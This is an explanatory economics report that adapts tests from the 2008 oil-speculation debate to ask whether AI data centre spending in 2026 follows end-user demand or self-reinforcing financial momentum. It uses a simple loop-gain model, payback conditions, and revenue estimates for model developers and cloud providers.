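# How to tell whether AI data centre spending follows real demand or self-reinforcing expectations

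## What the question is and where the methods come from

AI systems run in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers with power and cooling equipment. Companies are spending more on these buildings and the chips inside them than ever before, and investors and economists disagree about why. One possible explanation is that people and businesses want AI services and will pay enough for them to cover the cost. Another is that the spending has become self-reinforcing, with each round raising share prices, reported revenue and expectations, which then lead to more spending. These explanations can both be partly true, and they look much the same while spending is rising. Economists faced a similar problem from 2003 to 2008, when oil and food prices rose and many people blamed financial speculators. With some changes, the tests they used can help distinguish between the two explanations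 for data centre spending.

### The size of the spending

On 14 October 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that nine cloud companies would together spend $957 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. The nine companies are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. Analysts call the largest of them hyperscalers.

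*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four biggest spenders' own forecasts for 2026 and gets a smaller total of $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon forecasts about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion.

Much of the gap between the two totals comes from counting different companies. In TrendForce's August note, *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), the five American firms made up nearly 90% of the nine-firm total. If that share still holds, the four Chinese firms account for roughly $100 billion of the October figure and the American firms for about $860 billion, some $130 billion more than the big four forecast for themselves. Oracle's spending explains part of that difference. The rest is probably because TrendForce tends to estimate higher than the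 companies do. Its May note, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), projected that Amazon's cloud business alone would spend more than $230 billion, which is more than the whole of Amazon now expects to spend.

Accounting choices also change the totals. In July Microsoft told investors that it still planned to spend $190 billion in 2026, but would report about $175 billion because it had changed the expected useful lives of its data centres and offices (李, 2026, *微软未上调2026年资本开支指引，盘后拉涨*). More of its data centre leases will now count as operating leases, which accountants treat as ordinary rent, and fewer as finance leases, which they treat much like purchases. Meta will put up a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and then rent the finished buildings, so most of that construction will never appear in its capex. Amazon's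 capex, by contrast, overstates its data centre spending because it includes warehouses and delivery equipment. By Fitzgerald's count, the cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter.

Other estimates cover different spending. In July, FactSet, a financial data company, put hyperscaler spending near $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The research firm Dell'Oro expects data centre capex by all companies worldwide to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). About $1 trillion a year is a fair round number for the total. It is safer to measure growth over time with a single series, such as Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which rises from $97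 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

### What the money buys and how it comes back

Most of the spending buys computers. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Microsoft's split is similar. Two thirds of the $41 billion it spent in the quarter to June went on short-lived assets, chiefly processors, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元*. The processors that matter most for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. The industry measures the size of a data centre by the power it can draw. TrendForce expected the world's data centres to reach about 155 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2026, up 29% in a year.

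The split between computers and buildings matters because they wear out at different speeds. Alphabet assumes that its servers last six years and its data centres seven to 40. If $100 of capex is divided in Alphabet's proportions and spread evenly over those lives, the servers cost about $11 a year and the buildings between $1 and $5. So each $100 has to bring in roughly $12 to $16 a year just to replace what wears out, before the owner pays for power, staff or capital. Most of that income has to arrive within six years, whereas a railway's owner could wait decades for traffic.

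Owners earn the money back in three main ways. They can rent out the machines, usually at a price per GPU-hour (one hour's use of one graphics processor). They can run AI models on the machines and sell access by subscription or by usage. Or they can use the machines for products they already sell, as Meta does when it uses AI to choose which advertisements to show. Amazon's management says AI also brings in money indirectly, because customers who buy AI services also buy more ordinary storage and computing.

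The buyers go well beyond the nine firms. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) mentions Tesla, government-backed projects, the developers of AI models, and "neoclouds", which are younger companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. A neocloud's customer may be a hyperscaler or a model developer that depends on investors' money. Rent from such a customer is real revenue for the neocloud, but it is weak evidence of what the final users of AI will pay.

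### Fundamentals and reflexive momentum

Because of that last point, this report defines the two explanations by where the money comes from. *Fundamentals* means users' present and future willingness to pay for AI services out of their own income, compared with the cost of supplying those services. *Reflexive momentum* means spending that rises because earlier spending raised expectations, share prices or reported revenue, without a matching rise in what users will pay.

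The word "future" makes the first definition hard to apply. Meta told investors in October that Muse, its AI system, is very expensive to run, and that it expects to cut the cost more than tenfold within a year, which would make Muse profitable once its revenue has grown. If that forecast is right, Meta's spending rests on fundamentals that have not yet shown up in any accounts; otherwise it rests on a mistaken belief, and nobody can tell which from Meta's 2026 figures alone.

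The idea of reflexivity comes from the investor George Soros, who set it out in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Soros observed that people in markets both try to understand their situation and act on that understanding, which changes the situation. He wrote this as two functions, where x is the situation and y is the participants' view of it. Understanding gives y = f(x), and action gives x = φ(y). Substituting the second into the first gives y = f(φ(y)), so the view depends partly on itself. For example, a bank's opinion of house prices determines how much it lends to house buyers, and its lending then moves house prices.

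One of Soros's cases was the boom in American conglomerates in the late 1960s, and some made-up numbers show how it worked. Suppose a company earns $100 a year and has 100 shares. Investors expect it to grow fast, so they pay 30 times earnings, or $30 a share. The company then buys a slower-growing business that also earns $100 a year. The price is only ten times earnings, or $1,000, which the company pays by issuing about 33 new shares. The merged company earns $200 on 133 shares, so earnings per share have risen from $1 to $1.50, although neither business is selling more than before. Investors see the growth they expected, the share price rises, and the company can do it again. The process ends when the company runs out of targets large enough to matter, or when investors stop paying 30 times earnings.

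Soros thought that a boom of this sort needs both a real trend and a mistaken belief about it. Strong demand for AI plainly exists, but it does not rule out reflexive momentum, which would need some such demand to start from. A test therefore has to measure how much of the spending that demand can account for.

Some self-reinforcing processes belong with fundamentals rather than reflexive momentum. For example, more computing power makes better models, which attract more paying users, whose payments justify more computing power. This loop belongs with fundamentals because users' payments rise along with the spending. IDC (2026), a market research firm, called data centre spending a "self-reinforcing investment cycle" when reporting a lasting gain for chip makers, but the phrase could describe either kind of loop.

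### The dispute over oil and food prices

On 20 May 2008, Senator Susan Collins told a US Senate committee that oil, which had been approaching $95 a barrel in December 2007, was now above $125 (Collins, 2008, *Statement of Senator Susan M. Collins*). Food prices had also risen sharply. The committee wanted to know whether institutional investors were contributing to these increases, and Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, said that they were.

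Masters was talking about index funds. In the early 2000s, pension funds and university endowments began to hold futures in 25 commodities, in the fixed proportions of a published index, much as they might hold a fund of shares. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In *Testimony of Michael W. Masters*, Masters (2008) told the senators that the money in these strategies had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion in March 2008, while the prices of the 25 commodities rose by 183% on average. Masters argued that a pension fund that has decided to put 2% of its assets into commodities will buy at whatever price it finds, that higher prices then draw in more such investors, and that the prices of physical goods follow the futures. He called the result "virtual hoarding", and it is essentially the same process as reflexive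 momentum.

The testimony compared index investors' purchases with Chinese demand. Over five years, China's annual oil consumption had risen by 920 million barrels, and index investors had bought futures for 848 million barrels. But China burned the extra oil every year, while the funds took no oil off the market because they replaced each contract with a later one before it fell due. A 183% price rise would by itself turn $13 billion into about $37 billion, so higher prices caused some, though not most, of the growth in index investment that Masters offered as a cause of them.

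Masters also had to infer the oil positions, since the regulator published index holdings for only twelve farm commodities. Kansas City wheat belonged to just one of the two main indices, so Masters divided the value of index holdings in that wheat by its weight in the index (0.82%) and got a total of about $49 billion for the whole index in January 2006. Oil's weight then gave the amount in oil. The estimates were rough where official figures existed to check them. For ordinary wheat, the method gave about 140,000 contracts, while the regulator had counted 182,000. Anyone estimating what end users pay for AI from the accounts of companies that do not publish the figure will have to make similar inferences.

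The claim spread quickly. Within two weeks Gerry Ramm of the Petroleum Marketers Association was citing Masters's "index speculators" to another Senate committee, as the Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal records. Many economists were unconvinced. In *Fuels on the Hill* (2008), a New York Times column published that June, the economist Paul Krugman put Masters among the "experts" who tell Congress what it likes to hear. Others suggested that oil producers were holding back supply or running out of it, or that fast growth in Asia was raising consumption. Kilian and Murphy (2011), in *The Role of Inventories and Speculative Trading in the Global Market*, later built a statistical model to compare speculation, supply and consumption as explanations, and favoured consumption. They pointed out that the answer mattered for policy, since limits on futures trading make sense only if speculation is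 the cause. The price alone couldn't settle the question, even when oil fell below $40 at the end of 2008, because either a burst bubble or a deep recession would have brought it down.

The two sides drew on three kinds of evidence, and each has a counterpart in computing.

Masters himself used the movement of money as evidence. In a flow study, researchers measure how much a given group of investors puts into a market and test whether prices or quantities there move with it. But rising prices also attract money, as Masters stressed, so the two tend to rise together whichever is the cause. For data centres, the relevant flows are borrowing, share sales and chip suppliers' investments in their own customers.

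Economists turned to timing to get round that problem. They usually use the Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, to check whether past values of one series, such as index funds' holdings, improve a forecast of another, such as the oil price, that already uses the oil price's own past. In computing, the same test can check whether users' payments help to forecast capex, or capex helps to forecast payments. Capex that helps to forecast payments may still be a response to real demand, since a company that correctly foresees demand will build before it arrives.

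Another method uses inventories. If speculation holds the price of oil above the level at which people want to use all that is produced, the surplus should build up in storage. Kilian and Murphy used inventories to infer traders' expectations, which nobody can observe directly. Traders who foresee a shortage buy oil to store, which raises stocks and prices together. A boom in consumption also raises prices, but gives no such reason for stocks to grow. In computing, the closest equivalents to stored oil are chips in warehouses and servers that are switched on but idle.

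### From a price to a quantity

These oil-market tests are worth applying to computing because in both markets buyers act on guesses about conditions years ahead, new supply arrives slowly, and a shortage gives everyone a reason to order early. Some component makers now ask for payment in advance to guarantee delivery, which TrendForce gave as one reason for raising its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%.

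The main difference is that Masters and the economists were arguing about the price of oil, while the AI argument is about the amount of investment. Index funds produced no oil, so if they had any effect, it was to make existing oil more expensive. Money spent on data centres builds new capacity, so too much of it should eventually make computing cheaper, as owners with idle machines cut the price of a GPU-hour. In the oil dispute a high price was grounds for suspicion, but a high GPU rental price supports the case for real demand, at least until the capacity now under construction opens.

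Heavy buying does, though, raise the prices of scarce inputs such as chips and memory, much as Masters thought index funds had raised the price of oil. Growth in capex therefore reflects higher prices as well as more equipment. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that spending on servers of all kinds will rise by 54% in 2026 and the number shipped by only about 12%, with most of the growth in spending coming from more expensive components and more powerful machines. TrendForce expects the value of AI servers to rise from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027 while shipments grow by about 36%, which implies that average revenue per AI server will rise by about 40%. Part of that increase pays for extra computing power, and the rest comes from higher prices. A test that treats every dollar of capex as new capacity will overstate how fast companies are building.

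Another difference from oil is that computing time can't be stored. A speculator who is wrong about oil this year can hold it and sell next year, but an hour of idle computing is lost, and the chip itself loses value as better ones come out. This makes hoarding chips expensive, so a large idle stock should be rarer than in oil, and stronger evidence of speculation when it does appear. Investment in data centres can also be slower to reverse. An index fund could leave the oil market in an afternoon by selling its contracts, whereas Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, for equipment, energy and other supplies. Spending under commitments like these can continue for a while after expectations change, so a test of whether investment follows expectations within a quarter or two may miss the link.

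There is also much less data on the AI boom. Kilian and Murphy had 439 monthly observations, from February 1973 to August 2009, covering several oil shocks with different causes. The AI boom has so far produced about fifteen quarterly reports from each of a handful of companies, and spending rose in nearly all of them.

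## The feedback loop and what each explanation predicts

Reflexive momentum requires one round of spending to cause the next without demand from users. In computing, this could happen in four steps. A cloud company buys chips, and the chip maker records the purchase as revenue. Investors see that revenue growing, forecast more growth, and bid up the shares of the chip maker and other companies in the business. Higher share prices make money easier to raise, because a company can get the same cash by selling a smaller stake, and lenders feel safer when a borrower is worth more. The companies then spend the new money on more chips.

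Anthropic's funding rounds show how strong the third step can be. According to Peterson's *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, and $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors received about 7% of the company each time, but the second round brought in five times as much money. In November, Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). It can spend this money on computing, as it has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade.

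But Anthropic's annualised sales also rose, from over $5 billion in August 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Investors were paying less per dollar of sales in May than in September, so sales growth could account for the whole rise in the valuation. A higher valuation that pays for more computing fits either explanation.

A shorter version of the loop does not involve the stock market. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemic against the valuations of model developers, describes a cloud company buying a stake in a developer, which then spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company gains revenue, and the resulting costlier models help to justify a higher valuation at the developer's next funding round. This is a form of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer who then buys the supplier's products.

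The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, sees something similar across the whole economy. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* says that optimism about AI kept finance cheap and plentiful during 2025, while AI companies borrowed record amounts and capex surged. Its January 2026 bulletin, *Financing the AI boom*, adds that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations.

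### Feedback that runs through users

Productive feedback, in which more computing leads to better models and then to paying users, differs from reflexive momentum because it includes payments from users. Peterson notes that when a shortage of computing limits sales, new capacity can increase them directly. If investors stopped supplying money, productive feedback would continue at whatever pace customers' payments could fund, whereas reflexive momentum would stop.

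Momentum can also improve fundamentals later. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which companies build more when the market values existing capital above its replacement cost. AI capital does work that people used to do, so income shifts towards the owners of capital. They save more of it, which eventually lowers interest rates. Once companies have installed enough capital, the lower rates make it worth keeping even after share prices fall back. If investors discover before then that they were overoptimistic, the economy returns to where it started.

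In the January 2026 version of Caballero's paper, rational investors start the boom just by coordinating on optimistic beliefs, and a loss of confidence could end it without any bad news about AI. In the July revision, the boom starts only after a period of real overvaluation. Both versions show that such a process is possible but don't estimate how likely it is. Momentum in 2026 could also improve the fundamentals of 2030, because cheaper capital lowers the cost of supplying AI. Evidence of momentum today would therefore not prove that the data centres will end up useless.

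### A minimal model

A simple model shows why the size of the spending can't settle the question:

Sₜ = F + g × Sₜ₋₁

Here Sₜ is spending in one period and Sₜ₋₁ is spending in the period before. F is the part that demand justifies. The loop gain, g, is the extra spending that one dollar of spending induces through expectations and finance alone. With g at 0.3 and periods of a year, a dollar spent this year causes 30 cents of spending next year, 9 cents the year after, and so on. If F and g stay the same, spending settles where S = F + gS, or

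S = F / (1 − g)

This requires g to be below 1. If g is 1 or above, each round is at least as big as the one that caused it, so spending grows until something outside the model stops it.

Now take two imaginary industries. In the demand-led one, F is 70 and g is 0.3, so spending settles at 70/0.7 = 100. In the loop-led one, F is 30 and g is 0.7, so it settles at 30/0.3, which is also 100. Anyone who sees only the total can't tell them apart. They do respond differently to some shocks:

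| Change | Demand-led: spending settles at | Loop-led: spending settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| F falls by a tenth | 90 | 90 |
| g falls by 0.1 | 87.5 | 75 |
| Both of these | 78.8 | 67.5 |
| g falls to zero | 70 | 30 |

A 10% fall in demand-based spending eventually reduces total spending by 10% in both industries. The initial fall is 7 in the demand-led industry but only 3 in the loop-led one, so each dollar of lost demand reduces total spending more than twice as much in the loop-led industry. The decline is also slower in that industry. After three periods, total spending is still 93.4, while in the demand-led industry it is 90.3, close to the final level of 90. Spending that holds up well for a year after demand weakens is therefore poor evidence that demand was supporting it.

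A fall in g separates the industries much more clearly, but in practice F and g would probably fall together. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, argues that because financing for Western data centres depends on confidence, disappointing demand would also tighten finance.

The value of g need not stay constant, because it is the product of the loop's separate steps. Suppose each dollar of spending adds 80 cents to suppliers' revenue, each dollar of revenue adds $10 to share values, each dollar of share value lets companies raise 5 cents, and they spend three quarters of what they raise on data centres. Then g = 0.8 × 10 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.3. If investors become more hopeful and instead add $20 of value per dollar of revenue, g doubles to 0.6. Spending in the demand-led industry then climbs from 100 towards 175, although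 demand hasn't changed.

The model rules out constant F and a constant g below 1 as an explanation of the current boom, because each increase in spending would then be smaller than the one before. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capex for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose by $76 billion in 2024 and $155 billion in 2025, and the paper's forecast for 2026 implies a rise of $374 billion. If F and g were both constant, g would have to be above 2 to produce those figures. It is more likely that F, g or both rose.

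Productive feedback makes g harder to measure. Suppose F consists of a fixed part, 30, plus 0.4 of last period's spending, because the new computing wins users whose payments justify that much more. With g at 0.3, spending again settles at 100, and F settles at 70. An analyst who compares each period's spending with the last will find that a dollar leads to another 70 cents, exactly as in the loop-led industry. What differs is that demand justifies 70 of the spending here and only 30 there, so the analyst needs to know what users pay. (Finance matters more in this version, too. If g fell to zero, spending would drop to 50, because less computing would also mean fewer paying users.)

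### Building ahead of demand

Some spending fits neither current demand nor momentum, because companies have to order buildings and chips years before customers use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study, describes the risk of building too much and never earning the money back, and the risk of building too little and offering slow or unreliable services when demand arrives. A company can therefore build a lot on a reasonable forecast without any feedback loop. If the forecast is right, the spending belongs to F. If it is wrong, the company has made an ordinary mistake, and the spending counts as momentum only if it raised the forecasts that led to more spending.

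Wachter and Wachter infer managers' forecast for AI from their firms' spending. The five firms they study spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that spending just replaced it, the firms started with $620 billion of capital. Suppose managers expect AI to become M times as productive and want M times as much capital. They then spend $620 billion × (M − 0.75) in the first year, and a quarter of $620 billion × M in each of the next three years to replace what wears out. The total matches the $2.45 trillion that Wachter and Wachter expect the firms to spend from 2024 to 2027 if M is about 2.7.

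So managers who were spending optimally would expect AI to become about 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter list three ways this belief could be too high: a collective bubble, a wrong bet on the direction of the technology, or a coordination failure in which each firm acts sensibly given what the others do but together they build too much.

A race can produce this last problem even when every forecast is correct. Suppose five firms compete for a market worth 100, and each firm's share of the market equals its share of the total investment. If the other four each invest 16, the fifth also does best by investing 16. Each firm then receives 20 and makes a profit of 4. A firm that alone cut its investment to 8 would receive about 11 and make a profit of about 3, so no firm has a reason to cut on its own, even though all would gain if they cut together. The small profit also leaves little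 room for forecasting errors. If the market turns out to be worth 75, each firm receives 15 and loses 1.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, fits a more elaborate model of this kind of contest to company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that investment is around 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to price. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a published conversation, the economist Jason Furman doubts that assumption because customers can easily switch between AI models.

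Racing between companies also complicates the model. If Microsoft builds because Amazon did, Amazon's spending causes more spending without involving share prices or lenders, and an analyst could easily count this effect in g. Because racing can also cause overbuilding, overbuilding alone is not evidence of momentum.

### Predictions

The three explanations lead to different expectations about six kinds of evidence:

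| Evidence | Demand already here | Demand foreseen, or a race to serve it | Reflexive momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user revenue | Covers most of the cost and grows with capacity | Small beside spending at first, then catches up | Stays small beside spending; suppliers depend on customers who live on investors' money |
| Financing | Mostly cash from paying customers | Savings, loans and share sales, on terms that reflect forecast revenue | Loans and share sales that grow with share prices; suppliers fund their own customers |
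| Timing | Users' payments rise before spending or alongside it | Spending rises first and payments follow | Share prices and easy finance come before spending; payments don't catch up |
| Idle capacity | Little, apart from machines awaiting installation | Some, until the expected users arrive | More and more, while owners keep ordering |
| GPU rents | Stay above the cost of supply as new capacity opens | May dip when capacity opens early, then recover | High while construction lags, then below the cost of supply |
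| Share prices | Move with news about customers | Move with news about future demand and who is winning | Move spending even without news about customers |

Current demand is the easiest explanation to check, because it requires users to be paying now. Foresight and momentum are hard to tell apart early on, since in both cases spending comes before revenue. Their predictions differ on whether the revenue eventually comes, which may take years to find out, and on how companies respond when financing conditions change for reasons unrelated to AI. If interest rates rise, for example, a company building on a firm forecast should trim its plans a little, because capital costs more. A company in a feedback loop should cut much further, because its lenders and shareholders were the reason for the plan.

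Shortages can make several rows less useful for telling the explanations apart. According to the BIS, shortages of chips and power may lead companies to sign long contracts to lock in capacity, which adds to overinvestment. During a shortage, order books would be full and rents high under all three explanations. Statistical tests for explosive share prices have a similar weakness, because explosive growth in fundamentals can also cause explosive growth in prices.

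### Different answers for different layers

Applying the table to "AI" as a whole could give a misleading average. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, divide the industry into layers and ask what supports each layer and what could go wrong in it.

Chip makers have the most visible support. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported $81.6 billion of revenue in one quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres, and its margins are high. Wang and Chen worry mainly that a few customers account for most of the demand and that customers may order twice during a shortage and cancel later. Cloud companies have steady business from other products, but some of their AI spending is defensive. They invest to avoid losing existing customers, which can be rational even if the investment earns very little.

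Wang and Chen propose a payback condition for cloud companies. Each year's AI revenue should at least cover capital spending divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs and a return on the capital invested. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on computers that cost $10 billion a year to run, and its investors want a 10% annual return. It needs about $37 billion of revenue a year if the computers last six years, and $45 billion if they last four. The same revenue could therefore meet the condition at one company but not at another that expects its computers to wear out sooner.

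Data centre developers may borrow for longer than the chips in their buildings remain useful or their tenants stay. For model companies, Wang and Chen are most concerned about computing costs, cheap rivals and revenue from related parties. They expect stronger signs of a bubble in private companies' valuations, AI applications and speculative data centre projects than among profitable infrastructure suppliers. They specify tests of this but don't run them, so their overall conclusion of "localized bubble dynamics" rests on their reading of other people's evidence.

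The verdict may also be too favourable to the chip makers. Their revenue is the cloud companies' capex, so a feedback loop would also produce strong chip revenue, and a layer can be profitable today while still depending on momentum two layers away. Wang and Chen recognise this problem in their hypothesis that bubble risk rises when companies justify capex by future demand from firms whose own revenue depends on other companies' AI capex. Applying that hypothesis to Nvidia requires tracing its sales through the cloud companies and model developers to whoever finally pays.

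The gain can also differ between layers. A bad month in the markets affects a developer that must borrow before each project, but a cloud company that pays for data centres out of its existing profits can ignore it. Estimating one g for the whole industry would hide where a reversal might start.

### Every test is also a test of the analyst's model

Nobody observes F directly, so an analyst has to estimate it from assumptions about future sales, costs and the lifetime of equipment, and attribute the rest of the spending to something else. If spending has settled at 100, then the loop gain is g = 1 − F/100. With the same data, an analyst who estimates F at 70 will calculate a loop gain of 0.3, and one who estimates it at 50 will calculate 0.5.

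Economists call this the joint-test problem. Wang and Chen take it from Eugene Fama, who raised it about tests of whether markets price shares correctly. Such a test is always a test of both the market's price and the analyst's theory of what the price should be, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

Peterson calculated how much annual revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If investors require a return of 15% a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash, the two companies together need $2.79 trillion. If investors require 10% and the cash margin reaches 40%, they need $733 billion. Someone who expects combined sales of $1.5 trillion would call both companies overpriced on the first set of assumptions and underpriced on the second. The required return matters more than the margin.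 Lowering it to 10% while keeping the margin at 25% cuts the revenue needed to about $1.2 trillion. In the 15% case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that would arrive after the tenth year, and evidence from 2026 can do little to confirm it.

Experienced economists get this wrong. In the Krugman conversation, Furman recalls calling Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when the company was worth more than Ford or General Motors but made fewer than 100,000 cars. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. Furman also points out that a small chance of an AI company dominating the economy could justify its valuation. But multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff can justify almost any price, so we can never identify a bubble using a theory of fundamentals that puts no limit on this reasoning.

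Some tests depend less on this kind of valuation. An analyst can count idle servers, or check whether spending reacts to a rise in interest rates, without forecasting 2036 revenue. These tests have their own assumptions, such as how many spare machines a well-run data centre needs. But a mistake about spare machines is unlikely to come with a matching mistake about discount rates, so if both kinds of test suggest a high g, the result is less likely to come from the analyst's model.

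## How much of the spending end users pay for

The most direct evidence of demand is what people pay for AI today. To measure it, an analyst adds up the AI revenue of every company in the industry, then subtracts sales between AI companies and purchases funded with investors' money. The remainder is end-user revenue, which comes from customers who do not depend on the AI investment boom.

### Counting each dollar once

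An estimate of what end users spend has to exclude sales between AI companies, because the same dollar passes through several of them. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of Cursor, a program that uses AI models to write software. When a customer pays Cursor $100, roughly $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI for their models, and roughly $30 of that goes on to a cloud company for computing. The three companies' revenue adds up to $190, although the customer paid only $100. The research firm Exponential View avoids this double counting by crediting each company only with what it keeps, which here is $40 for Cursor, $30 for the model developer and $30 for the cloud company.

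This method also excludes some spending funded by investors. Suppose a company like Cursor charges only $40 for the same service, still pays $60 for the models, and covers the $20 loss with investors' money. The other two companies keep $30 each, and subtracting the $20 loss from their combined $60 leaves $40, which is what the customer paid. But the method can't exclude investors' money spent by a start-up that has no sales yet and uses AI to write its own software, because its payments to Anthropic look like any other customer's.

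Nobody publishes a figure for that kind of spending, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much it could matter. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's filing for its share listing, the five largest customers supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If investors paid for everything those five bought, and the whole industry looked like Anthropic, end-user revenue would be about a fifth lower than the headline total. The gap may be smaller, because some of the five could be highly profitable, or larger, because investors may also fund purchases by the thousands of small start-ups among the other customers.

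Exponential View's total for generative AI, after removing overlaps, was $110 billion over twelve months. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives Exponential View's estimate of the annual pace in June 2026 as about $175 billion. Subtracting a fifth would leave about $140 billion.

Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, gets a much lower figure by counting only revenue supported by company filings or executives' statements. After removing overlaps, Dubach puts this revenue at $63 billion to $73 billion as of May 2026. The estimate covers sales to businesses and misses companies that disclose little, so it is a lower bound. The broadest definition Dubach examines gives $1.48 trillion. Definitions that broad can include the full price of any device with an AI feature, so they are no use for judging whether AI revenue covers the cost of the data centres.

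### Gross and net, annualised and actual

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The gap comes from a difference in how sales through partners were treated, not from any loss of sales between the two reports.

When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts that share at about 20%. The $70 billion counted partner sales in full because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. If OpenAI's share was 20% on all of those sales, customers were spending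 $45 billion a year directly with OpenAI and $25 billion through partners, of which OpenAI kept $5 billion.

Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The full amount is the better measure of what users pay, because the customer spent $100. But an analyst who uses it must also subtract the sale from the cloud company's revenue to avoid counting it twice.

Annualised revenue causes a different problem because there is no standard way to calculate it. Companies usually take the revenue of a recent month or quarter and scale it up to a full year. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Landymore (2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*) writes that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection based on recent usage.

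A fast-growing company's revenue figure depends heavily on the period used. Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. All three figures can be right, even though the largest is more than twice the smallest.

Exponential View's figures of $110 billion and $175 billion both describe the middle of 2026, but people who repeat them often get the period wrong. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary on an investment society's forum, gives the first as revenue for 2025 and the second as a forecast for 2026. This implies growth of about 60% a year, but actual growth has been several times faster.

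The latest quarterly figures are as follows:

| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Partner sales in full |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion | Only OpenAI's share of some partner sales |
| Amazon Web Services | $46 billion | AI and ordinary cloud services |
| Microsoft Azure | About $33 billion | AI and ordinary cloud services |

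Anthropic's figure comes from its amended filing, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI is a private company, so its figure is inferred from 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), which puts Anthropic's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's. That comparison overstates Anthropic's lead. Multiplying OpenAI's revenue by the ratio of the $70 billion figure to the $50 billion figure would raise it to $14 billion, and Anthropic's revenue would then be only about 1.2 times OpenAI's.

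### AI revenue inside cloud revenue

The cloud figures come from Haranas (2026), *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, which also reports that Google Cloud's sales rose 103% in a year. None of the three companies formally separates AI sales from sales of ordinary services such as web hosting and databases. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* judged that ordinary services probably still made up the larger part of sales.

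Adding up the four rows of the table and multiplying by four gives about $425 billion a year, well over twice Exponential View's total, even without Google. Some of the excess is revenue unrelated to AI, and some is the model developers' own spending, which the cloud companies report as sales.

Users' payments can currently cover what Anthropic pays for computing. Sacra puts its computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Its customers paid $17 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year. OpenAI, by contrast, expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, according to Forlini. Any of that extra money spent on computing becomes revenue for the cloud companies, although it didn't come from users.

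A count of AI sales can also be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the leading developers use only part of the world's AI computing. Some of the rest improves products that companies already sell, such as Meta's advertising. Meta records the extra income as advertising revenue, not AI sales.

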